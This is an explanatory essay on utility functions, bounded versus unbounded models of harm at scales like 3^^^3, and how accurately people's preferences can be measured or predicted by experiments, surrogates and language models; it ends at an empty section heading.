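# How accurately human preferences can be modelled, for decisions about billions of people and for thought experiments about 3^^^3

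## What are a utility function, a bound and the number 3^^^3?

A utility function is a numerical model of what someone prefers. It gives each possible outcome a number so that, of any two gambles, the person prefers the one with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's number times its probability. Economists use utility functions to study choice under risk, and moral philosophers use them to study questions such as how much worse a harm becomes when it affects more people.

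Nobody has written down a complete utility function for a real person, and any attempt will contain errors. How much the errors matter depends on the question. Suppose a health ministry must choose between two vaccination programmes, and a rough model of what its citizens want puts the first well ahead. The first may still come out ahead even if the model is wrong by a factor of two about how much worse people think a death is than a month of illness. Suppose a philosopher then applies the same model to a choice that affects 3^^^3 people, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The answer now depends on how the model behaves at a scale where no one has ever made a choice, and models that give the same answer for every vaccine can give completely different answers at that scale.

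### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A person's preferences don't necessarily fit any set of numbers. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found the conditions under which they do. Daniel Bernoulli had already proposed in 1738 that people judge a gamble by its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern tried to derive this rule from a person's preferences over lotteries, as HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

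They needed four conditions, or axioms. Completeness requires that, given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that, with the same preferences, there is some probability of A at which she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble between A and C. Independence requires that her preference between two things stays the same when each is combined with the same third thing, at the same odds, in a gamble. For example, if she prefers tea to coffee, she also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

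If someone's preferences meet all four conditions, some utility function represents them. Conversely, if someone maximises the expected value of a utility function, their preferences meet all four conditions. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) proves both directions in a form that a computer can check.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. Suppose a planner faces an epidemic in which the best outcome is no deaths and the worst is 1,000. We set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. To find the utility of 400 deaths, we ask her to choose between 400 deaths for certain and a gamble that leads to either no deaths or 1,000. She takes the gamble if the chance of no deaths is 99% and refuses it if the chance is 10%. If she switches at 70%, the utility of 400 deaths is 0.7. She would have switched at 60% if she cared only about the average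 number of deaths, so the difference measures her dislike of risk. We can use this number to predict her other choices. She will choose 400 certain deaths over a coin toss between no deaths and 1,000, which has an expected utility of 0.5, but she will accept the gamble if the chance of no deaths is 80%.

The 1 and the 0 in this recipe were arbitrary. Any other pair would work as long as the better outcome got the higher number, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different zeros and units for the same temperatures. One can multiply a whole utility function by any positive number and add any constant without changing any preference. So "twice as much utility" has no meaning by itself, but it is meaningful to compare two differences in utility. For this planner, the step from 1,000 deaths to 400 is worth more than twice as much as the step from 400 to none. Two people's utility functions also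 share no common unit, so the theorem gives no way to add one person's utility to another's, and anyone who wants a total for a population must make a further assumption.

Each axiom has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes completeness as "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality", because a person may be unable to rank two options without being indifferent between them. Without continuity, someone can prefer one thing infinitely more than another. For example, they might refuse any sum of money if accepting it made a death even slightly more likely. Many real choices violate independence, and the best-known rival theories, including prospect theory, drop it.

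Von Neumann and Morgenstern could treat the probabilities in expected utility as objective chances, like those of a roulette wheel, while many later theorists take them to be a person's degrees of belief, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*. There is no such objective chance for a stranger's threat to harm an astronomical number of people, so its probability can only be a degree of belief.

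### Utility, happiness and the brain

The word "utility" came to economics from Jeremy Bentham and the utilitarians, who used it to mean something close to pleasure. In the theorem, utility is a scale for describing choices under risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that this scale had any normative significance, as Quiggin (2002) points out in *Expected utility*. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may expect months of discomfort and no lasting gain in happiness. If she prefers to give it, her utility function assigns a higher number to the world in which she does. The function can also cover events she will never experience, such as what happens to her grandchildren after her death.

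A utility function also isn't a quantity in the brain, because the theorem concerns only preferences and assumes no particular mechanism behind them. Neurons can fire only so fast, and the concentration of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, stays within limits. It would take further argument to show that these limits also bound utility.

### Bounded, unbounded and infinite

A utility function is bounded if its values always stay between a fixed finite floor and ceiling, however good or bad the outcome. An unbounded function lacks a floor or a ceiling, but each of its values is still finite. The whole numbers are unbounded in the same way, since there is no largest one even though each is finite.

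A bounded utility function can keep rising without ever reaching its bound, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, ... keeps rising without reaching 1. A person with a bounded function can therefore regard every additional death as making things worse, but the amount of harm they assign to each one must eventually shrink towards zero.

The unit of utility is arbitrary, so one can rescale any bounded function to run from 0 to 1, and the height of its upper bound means nothing in itself. Whether a bound exists, however, would show in a person's choices. If her utility function has no lower bound, then for any probability, even one in a trillion trillion, some finite disaster is bad enough that she would accept the certain loss of her house to remove that chance of it. If her function has a lower bound, there is a probability so small that she would keep the house however bad the disaster.

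Infinite utility is a separate idea. A believer might want to assign infinite value to eternal life in heaven, but the continuity axiom does not allow it. The axiom requires some probability of heaven at which the believer would be indifferent between that gamble and a given finite good, and there is none, because any chance of an infinite good has a higher expected value than any finite good. If the utility function is unbounded, a gamble can still have infinite expected utility even though every prize is finite. Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each prize adds exactly 1 to the expected value, so the total grows without limit. The basic version of the theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it does not apply here. The companion entry on rivals to expected utility, in the Stanford Encyclopedia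 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists infinite or unbounded value first among four major challenges to the theory.

### Two models of harm to many people

Two simple formulas illustrate the difference. Both describe how bad one chooser considers it for *n* people to suffer the same harm, and leave out everything else about the outcome. Here *s* is the badness of the harm when one person suffers it.

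The linear model is H(n) = s × n. Each further victim adds the same amount, and the total has no limit.

The saturating model is H(n) = s × n × K / (n + K), where K is a fixed number of people. When n is far below K, K / (n + K) is close to 1, so the model is close to linear. As n grows far beyond K, the total approaches s × K but never exceeds it.

Utility here is the negative of harm, so it has no lower bound in the linear model and a lower bound of −s × K in the saturating model. The table uses *s* = 1 and K = one trillion. Nothing in psychology or ethics singles out this value of K, which is only an example.

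| People who suffer the harm (n) | Linear model | Saturating model | Saturating as a share of linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 999,999 | 99.9999% |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 7.94 billion | 99.2% |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 500 billion | 50% |
| 10^15 | 10^15 | 999 billion | 0.1% |
| 10^100 | 10^100 | just under 1 trillion | about 1 part in 10^88 |
| 3^^^3 | 3^^^3 | just under 1 trillion | smaller than any fraction one could write out |

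For a harm to everyone alive, about 8 billion people, the two models differ by less than one per cent, so only an extremely precise survey of people's choices could tell them apart. In the bottom row, one model gives a total the size of a figure in a national budget, while the other gives a total too large for anyone to write out.

### How large 3^^^3 is

The carets stand for the arrows in a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, which repeats multiplication:

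3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

Two arrows repeat exponentiation:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

Towers of exponents are worked out from the top down, so 3^3^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, which is roughly 950 times the population of the world. Working from the bottom up would give (3^3)^3, which is only 19,683.

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation:

3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3) = 3^^7,625,597,484,987.

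The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponentiated 3s that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. A tower of one level is 3, a tower of two is 27, and a tower of three is about 7.6 trillion. A tower of four is 3 raised to the power of that number, and it has about 3.6 trillion digits, which would fill some 1.2 billion pages at 3,000 digits per page. By comparison, the number of atoms in the known universe, which *Pascal's Mugging* gives as 10^80, has 81 digits. A tower of five has so many digits that their count is trillions of digits long, and there are not enough atoms in the known universe to write it out.

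Writing "3^^^3" takes five characters. A short computer program can specify the calculation, even though no computer could ever print the result. A speaker can therefore briefly mention far more victims than he could ever count.

Arguments about ethics use two kinds of large numbers. Cosmically large numbers, such as 10^80 or 10^100, are on the scale of quantities in physics and cosmology, such as the number of atoms in the observable universe or the number of lives that might fit into a very long future. Mathematically large numbers, such as 3^^^3, don't correspond to a count of anything physical.

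The probability that a fair coin lands heads 332 times in a row is about one in 10^100. Such a run is extremely unlikely, but one can still picture it. Multiplying a stake of 10^100 lives by that probability gives an expected loss of about one life. To reduce a stake of 3^^^3 lives to the same expected loss, the number of heads in a row would have to be about 1.6 times a tower of 3s only one level shorter than the tower for 3^^^3. Dividing 3^^^3 by 10^100 leaves a number that is, for every practical purpose, still 3^^^3.

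The same contrast applies to the bound in the saturating model. If K is 10^100 instead of one trillion, the model differs from the linear one by less than one part in 10^90 for 8 billion people. No decision a government will ever face could reveal that difference. For 3^^^3 people, the two models still differ enormously.

### Two thought experiments

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used 3^^^3 in October 2007 in a dilemma known as Torture vs. Dust Specks. Someone must choose whether one person is horribly tortured for fifty years or 3^^^3 people each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. The specks have no further effects, such as causing a driver to crash. Philosophers and bloggers still argue over the answer, for example in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026).

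In Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky posed in the same year, a stranger demands five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation, which makes 3^^^3 negligible by comparison. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the chance that he is telling the truth is not nearly small enough to offset 3^^^^3, so someone who multiplies the two under the linear model seems obliged to pay.

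## How accurately can a person's preferences be measured or predicted?

To find the planner's utility function, we assumed that she had one switching point, at 70%, and would name the same one if asked again tomorrow. Researchers have tested assumptions like these for over seventy years, usually with gambles for small sums of money, and have found that people often violate them.

Researchers can find out what someone prefers in three ways. They can ask her, for example by having her name the lowest price at which she would sell a lottery ticket. This assumes that she knows the answer and that the form of the question doesn't change it. They can also watch what she chooses, which economists call revealed preference, but a choice shows what she wants only if they know what she believes. If she drives without a seat belt, she may care little about injury, or she may wrongly think that a crash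 is almost impossible. Finally, they can fit a model to her past choices and use it to predict others. This assumes that the model has roughly the right form and that she will treat new choices as she treated the old ones.

Each method is less accurate if the person's answers change from one day to the next, because even a perfect model of her preferences would then predict some of her answers wrongly.

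### How often do people repeat their own choices?

An experimenter can measure how consistently people choose by offering them the same two gambles more than once. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave subjects the same 100 choices between gambles on two separate occasions. Starmer (2000), in the review *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, reports that between a quarter and a third of subjects in this and several similar experiments switched their choice when a question was repeated.

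In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) showed 155 people 47 pairs of gambles four times each, with outcomes from losing £1 to winning £5. Across all the repetitions, people made the same choice 80.7% of the time. An earlier experiment with similar gambles had found 89.8%, but it compared only neighbouring rounds. Spicer and colleagues suspected that the order of the questions might explain some of the changes, but repeating some rounds in the same order made no difference.

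We can use the 80.7% to estimate how well any model could predict these choices. Suppose a person picks the gamble she tends to favour with probability *p* each time, independently of her earlier answers. Two of her answers to the same pair then match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 80.7% when *p* is about 89%. A model that always named her favoured gamble would therefore be right about 89% of the time. This assumes she is equally unsure about every pair. If she is instead certain about some pairs and picks at random between the others, the best model is right only 80.7% of the time. The ceiling for these gambles is therefore between about 81% and 89%, unless a model can also detect what changes her mind from one moment to the next.

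The limit on how accurately a person's choices can be predicted depends heavily on the questions. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students ten questions, each repeated three times with other questions in between. One easy question was a choice between $4.25 for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of less than a dollar and a one-quarter chance of $4.80. Only 1% of the students changed their answer to it. One hard question was a choice between a gamble with an even chance of 50 cents or $4.50 and a gamble that always paid between $1.60 and $2.80. On each of the four hard questions, between 39% and 51% of the students changed their answer at least once, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six. Overall, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question.

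People still answered inconsistently when the prizes were larger. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked new subjects one of the hard questions three times at ten times the stakes, half of them changed their answer at least once. In a similar test about dividing money between other participants, 42% did.

### Why do the answers change?

The simplest explanation is that people make mistakes. In the drift diffusion model, a person choosing between A and B collects noisy evidence about which she prefers, and her running total at each moment *t* is

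X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u(A) − u(B)) + ε(t).

Here *u* is her utility function, α sets how strongly the difference in utility affects the total, and ε is random noise. She picks A if the total rises above some threshold and B if it falls below the negative of that threshold. When the two utilities are close, the noise can easily make her pick the option with lower utility. Her utility function is stable, and an observer could recover it by averaging over many of her choices.

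The model predicts that people change their minds more often when the options are closer in value. Spicer and colleagues found that people were indeed more consistent when the gambles' average payouts differed more. But Agranov and Ortoleva designed their questions to separate closeness from difficulty, and difficulty mattered much more. One question offered 85 cents for certain or an even chance of 85 or 90 cents. The options differed by two and a half cents on average, yet only 6% of students changed their answer, because the gamble could never pay less than the certain option. On two of the hard questions, the gap was more than ten times as large, but 39% and 48% of the students changed their answers.

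Another explanation is that the preferences themselves change, perhaps with the person's mood or with what she is thinking about. She would then have a range of utility functions, and each choice would follow one of them.

Agranov and Ortoleva tested both explanations by asking students some of the questions three times in a row, after telling them that the questions would be repeated. Moods rarely change within seconds, and the students learned nothing new between repetitions. Even so, 71% of them changed their answer to at least one question. Most of those students later said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge. When offered a coin flip between the two gambles for five cents, 29% of the students paid for it at least once.

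Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay five cents to have a coin toss choose between A and B. If she prefers A to B, the independence axiom implies that she also prefers A to any coin toss between them. If she is exactly indifferent, the coin toss is no better than A, so she would keep her five cents. Adding a few cents to either option should also end exact indifference. But in *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023), most people chose to randomise in most of the questions, over very large ranges of values.

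Researchers still disagree about how many people hedge deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their repeated questions are evidence against changing preferences only if preferences stay the same for the few seconds between questions. Adeney later designed an experiment to separate the explanations for why people mix their choices, and concluded that noisy choice accounted for most of the mixing. Whether people vary their answers does seem to depend on the person as well as the question. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen had people make the same choice twenty times in each of four kinds of problem, and found that 52% varied their answers in all four kinds while 17% varied them in none.

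All of these explanations lead to a similar correction for our planner. She might always refuse the gamble at a 50% chance of no deaths and always accept it at 90%, but give mixed answers in between. We could still report 70% as the point where she accepts half the time, but it would be an average with a wide margin around it.

### Choosing and pricing

Averaging doesn't remove every inconsistency. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared long shots, which offer a low probability of a large prize, with safer bets, which offer a high probability of a smaller one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern known as preference reversal. Few did the opposite. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected the pattern to disappear under stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted when they tested this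 in 1979.

No single utility function can produce both answers. If she values the long shot at £10 and the safer bet at £8, she should choose the long shot.

Part of the pattern could still be noise. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) gives an example in which 100 people are equally likely to pick either bet, but their choices about the long shot vary more. When offered a fairly generous sum of money instead, each person takes the long shot over the money 27% of the time, but the safer bet over the money only 7% of the time. The chance that someone picks the long shot over the money, the money over the safer bet and the safer bet over the long shot is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 13%. The chance of the opposite cycle is under 3%. An experimenter who asked each question once would see a strong bias, although nobody really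 prefers one bet to the other.

Loomes and Pogrebna therefore asked each question several times. Their long shot was a 30% chance of £40, and their safer bet was a 70% chance of £15. They asked 101 people to choose between each bet and nine sure sums from £4 to £12, four times per sum. From these choices they estimated the sum at which each person would pick the bet half the time. The median value was a little over £9 for the safer bet and £7 for the long shot. When people chose directly between the bets, they took the safer one 83% of the time, as those values predict. Only 10 of the 101 people showed a strict reversal in either direction.

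When people had to state a price themselves, the classic reversal reappeared strongly, even among individuals whose choices had been consistent. They also priced all the bets higher than their choices implied. Loomes and Pogrebna found too much regularity within choices and within prices for noise to explain the gap between the two. People seem to think about the two tasks differently. When naming a price, they may start from the £40 prize and adjust too little for the 70% chance of winning nothing, whereas when choosing, they may focus on the chance of winning at all.

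Governments often ask people what they would pay for cleaner air or safer roads. If the same thing happens in those surveys, a cost-benefit analysis based on the stated prices could favour a project that the people surveyed would vote against.

Plott later argued that people discover their real preferences with practice and good incentives, so these anomalies should fade in markets. Starmer's review found the evidence for this mixed, and Sugden found preference reversal in repeated markets too. In Spicer and colleagues' experiment, people became more consistent as they repeated the choices, but they relied more on simple rules of thumb and didn't move closer to maximising expected value or expected utility. So practice can make someone's choices easier to predict without making the standard model fit them better.

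### Choice blindness

People may also fail to notice when someone else changes their choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials they also asked for reasons, and on three of those the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, many explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only that face had.

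The experiment is strong evidence against relying on the reasons people give, but weaker evidence about their preferences, because someone could have a stable preference between two faces and forget which one she picked. A follow-up, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson et al., 2014), provides more direct evidence. When people chose between the same faces again, they were more likely to pick a face if the experimenter had earlier led them to believe they had chosen it. The false feedback had changed what they preferred, or at least what they chose.

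### Is there a stable preference under the noise?

For some kinds of choice, the evidence supports the view that a person has a fixed utility function and expresses it imperfectly. For others, it supports the view that she often has no preference until someone asks, and then constructs one from whatever the question brings to mind.

When one option is clearly better, people choose it almost every time, which would be hard to explain if they invented their preferences on the spot. Their repeated choices also mostly form a consistent ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality points out that people can change their minds, so even a real contradiction between Monday's choice and Tuesday's doesn't prove that their preferences were inconsistent on either day.

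But a fixed function with random errors can't explain why people's choices differ systematically from the preferences implied by the prices they set. In *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2014) found that most individuals departed from the independence axiom in ways that adding random noise to a theory containing the axiom could not explain.

I think people have fairly stable preferences between options that differ a lot, but their answers to close or difficult comparisons depend partly on how they are asked. A utility function can represent the stable preferences well. For close or difficult comparisons, it will contain errors that no amount of data would remove, because those comparisons have no single right answer.

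### How well do models predict choices?

To predict real choices, a model needs a theory of what people value and an allowance for error. In Orme and Hey's version, a person picks gamble A over gamble B whenever V(A) − V(B) + ε is positive, where V is the value the theory gives to a gamble and ε is a random error with mean zero. They fitted several theories to each subject. According to Starmer, expected utility did as well as any other theory for almost 40% of the subjects. For the rest, at least one more complicated theory did better.

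Some critics think that utility functions are the wrong starting point for modelling people. Kaj Sotala, in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, accepts that an extremely complex utility function could in principle describe a person, but doubts that this would be the most useful description. He prefers models of how people deliberate, in which attention moves between possible outcomes until one option has built up enough appeal. One reader replied that simple models of rational choice already predict a lot, such as how shoppers respond to a higher price.

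Researchers can use machine learning to see how much simple theories of choice miss. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected online choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They trained neural networks to predict these choices, and varied how closely each network had to follow an existing theory. Prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point and give uneven weight to probabilities, predicted the choices better than expected utility theory. Networks that also allowed a gamble's value to depend on the other gamble in the pair predicted them better still.

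Their score measures how closely a model predicts the proportion of people who pick each gamble. This is easier than predicting what an individual will pick. If 60% of people pick A and a model predicts 60%, its score is perfect, but a guess that a particular person will pick A will still be wrong 40% of the time.

In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Tobias Thomas and colleagues questioned how far the result generalises. Even when one gamble was plainly worse, the online participants' choices were closer to fifty-fifty than laboratory participants' choices. The networks had probably learned some of this extra noise along with people's preferences.

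Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to cover far more than gambles in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained a language model from Meta on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. Centaur was scored on the probability it assigned to the option each person chose, given that person's earlier choices in the same experiment.

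Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, agreed that Centaur predicts well, but found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's when it had to generate a series of choices itself. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also objected that it could recall far longer strings of digits than any human. Centaur may therefore predict the next choice in a familiar kind of experiment well but still be a poor model of the person making it.

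Other researchers have tried to simulate particular individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched about 69% of the participants' answers. When the participants took the same survey again two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The paper's reported accuracy of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

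Predictions have been less accurate on new questions. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) built simulations of individuals from their answers to a long series of surveys, then compared the simulations' answers with those of the same people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's averaged only about 0.2. The simulations often predicted what a typical person would say, but captured little of how people differed from one another.

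When a person chooses between two small gambles, a coin toss predicts the choice half the time, and the best possible model would be right roughly 80 to 90% of the time. The model's accuracy would be close to 100% when one option is clearly better, and much lower when neither is.

These numbers come from survey questions and from choices over small, familiar stakes. The largest prize in Loomes and Pogrebna's main pair of bets was £40, and Agranov and Ortoleva's students received about $19 on average. The choices that affected other people affected only a few. Even a perfect record of choices on this scale would fit both the linear model and the saturating one.

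## Can a human brain model a human decision-maker?

People were predicting each other's choices long before language models were trained to do it. A husband models his wife when he guesses what medical care she would want. A philosopher who writes down a utility function starts from her own sense of what matters, so she is modelling herself.

A human brain could fail to model a decision-maker's preferences because it lacks facts about them, even if they are its own (limited access), or because it is too small to hold or use all the facts (limited capacity). It could also fail because everything it could observe fits several different sets of preferences (limited identification), in which case more observation or memory would not settle which set is right. The argument that nobody can really model a human mind because no brain can contain a copy of itself is only about capacity, and it leaves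 open how much one person can learn about what another wants.

### Do people know their own reasons?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In their best-known experiment, shoppers judged four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

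Nisbett and Wilson drew much of their other evidence from experiments on attitude change. In one, by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, people who believed they had a free choice wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions shifted towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

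According to Nisbett and Wilson, someone who explains a choice usually relies on a general theory of why people make such choices. A shopper knows that people pick stockings for their quality, so she gives quality as her reason. Her explanation will often be right, but only because the theory is often right. An onlooker with the same theory should be able to explain her choice just as well.

Critics disputed both the evidence and its interpretation. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, concluded that the review of earlier research was selective and that the experiments did not rule out the influence of cues about what the experimenters expected. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that, in the stocking experiment, the position of the right-hand pair may have made it look brighter to some shoppers, who then truthfully reported choosing it for its brightness.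 Others may have thought the experimenter wanted a justification and looked for one on the spot. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, so a shopper could be aware of how she decided without knowing what had influenced her.

This distinction matters for a utility function. If a shopper chooses one pair of stockings because she wrongly thinks it is brighter, she is mistaken about the stockings, but she has still correctly reported that she likes bright ones.

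Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people know what they value better than an onlooker does. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards they reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a third, where people chose between films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but the correlations among the rest were still 0.75 and 0.82. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

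The researchers also paid observers to look at someone else's choices and infer the weights. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. This is strong evidence that people know more about their own choices than an onlooker would. The choosers were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right method, compared with one in six by guessing.

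The experiment made introspection relatively easy, because all nine attributes were on the screen and participants knew from the start to notice how they were choosing. Someone deciding whether to have a child has no such list. Still, people can apparently report a good deal about what they value in ordinary choices, even if they miss some of what influences those choices.

### How well do relatives predict a patient's choices?

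Doctors often ask a relative what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Researchers test these relatives, called surrogates, by asking patients who can still answer what they would want in medical scenarios, then asking the surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly 68% of the time.

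Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on dementia care and found a median agreement of 71%. The middle half of the figures fell between 64% and 75%, and the full range was 33% to 100%.

A coin toss would correctly predict whether a patient would accept or refuse a treatment half the time, so these relatives know something, but much less than one might expect after decades of marriage. One study in Clayton and colleagues' review, by William Smucker and colleagues (2000), compared 401 patients' surrogates with a statistical rule that predicted the most common preference for everyone. The rule was about as accurate as the surrogates, who were right about 75% of the time, so knowing the patient added little to what a stranger could learn from a survey.

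Some of the errors come from surrogates' own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates tried to follow their partners' wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It also suggested that some predictions were wrong because surrogates and their partners had different attitudes to risk. A wife might know that her husband dreads life on a ventilator but wrongly assume that he would accept the same odds of recovery as she would.

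One study suggests that a surrogate can also mispredict a patient's choice because she misunderstands the illness, even if she understands the patient's values. Among its 14 pairs, surrogates who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted every patient's choice correctly, while those who only heard a description were right 33% of the time. The sample is far too small to establish the size of the effect.

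It is less clear whether talking helps. In one study of 300 pairs, reviewed by Clayton and colleagues, the odds of a correct prediction were about 1.9 times as high if the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. A study of 2,750 couples found that discussion made spouses less likely to answer "don't know" but no less likely to be wrong. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement from prior discussion either, and *I Wish I Knew* reaches a similar conclusion about more recent research.

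Even a perfect surrogate would not score 100%, because patients sometimes change their answers between surveys. The size of the surrogate's brain doesn't explain the remaining errors, since most of these questions have only a few possible answers, which anyone could memorise.

### Can a brain hold a model of a brain?

No brain can hold a complete record of its own state and still have room to use it. A tiny brain made of ten on-off switches, for example, would need all ten to store a complete record of itself, leaving none to read the record or think about it. For the same reason, it could not store a complete record of another brain of the same size and keep working.

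A model of someone's preferences doesn't need to record every neuron, though. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot that must assign a value to every combination of 50 facts, each of which can be true or false. There are 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If the robot cares about only 20 of the facts, it needs 2^20 values, or about a million. If the value of each fact also doesn't depend on the others, the robot needs only 40 numbers, one for each fact being true and one for each being false, and can add up the ones that apply.

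The last step is exact only if the values are independent. A left glove is worth little without the right one, so adding separate values for the two gloves would give the wrong total. The modeller can fix this with an extra number for the pair, and can keep adding such corrections until the improvement is no longer worth the effort. The result is an approximate model that a person can hold in mind. The two models of harm to many people are even smaller. For any number of victims, the linear model uses only the number *s*, and the saturating model uses only *s* and *K*.

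### What do the self-prediction arguments rule out?

Some arguments are meant to show that prediction must fail even with unlimited memory or perfect knowledge of physics. The philosopher Karl Popper made one in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950). Suppose a machine in a deterministic world tries to predict its own future. It needs an exact description of its present state, but taking in that description changes its state. It then needs a new description, which changes its state again, so its information about itself is never complete and up to date. The machine also cannot know the result of a future calculation before it has done the equivalent work.

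Popper's argument rules out a machine that completely predicts itself. A separate machine could still predict the first, and the first could make rough predictions about itself. For example, a woman can correctly predict that she will drink coffee tomorrow without knowing the state of every neuron in her brain tonight.

In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), the neuroscientist Donald MacKay considered predictions made by someone else. Suppose a scientist examines Anna's brain and correctly predicts that she will order soup. If he tells her and she believes him, her brain is no longer in the state he examined, and she might order salad instead. He could look for a prediction that will come true if she believes it, but its truth may depend on her believing it, so she would not necessarily be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that Anna is not unconditionally bound to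 believe any complete prediction of her choice.

The scientist can still predict perfectly if he doesn't tell Anna his predictions. Many would still come true if he did. For example, if he tells her that she won't pour the soup over her head, she probably won't.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reactions to the forecast. Suppose a ministry announces that a share *x* of the population will get vaccinated, and people feel less need for the vaccine if they expect others to have it. Let the share who actually get vaccinated be 0.9 − 0.5*x*. If the ministry announces 80%, only 50% get vaccinated, but if it announces 60%, the forecast comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast that remains true after publication exists under quite general conditions, mainly that people's response changes continuously with the forecast. A contrarian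 who always does the opposite of a yes-or-no prediction doesn't respond continuously, so every definite prediction she hears will be wrong.

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), the physicist and philosopher Thomas Breuer proved more generally that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result applies to both classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or at random.

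For example, a system might have three switches, two of which make up the observer. The whole system has eight possible states but the observer has only four, so each state of the observer occurs in two states of the whole. If the observer always takes one of its states to mean that the third switch is on, it will be wrong whenever it is in that state and the switch is off. It can therefore identify at most four of the eight states exactly. But it can always narrow the eight possibilities to two, and an outside observer could distinguish all eight.

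Popper, MacKay and Breuer each rule out some kind of perfect knowledge, but their arguments don't rule out an approximate model or limit how close to perfect it can get. A surrogate who is right 70% of the time could improve a great deal before any of these limits mattered.

### Can behaviour alone reveal preferences?

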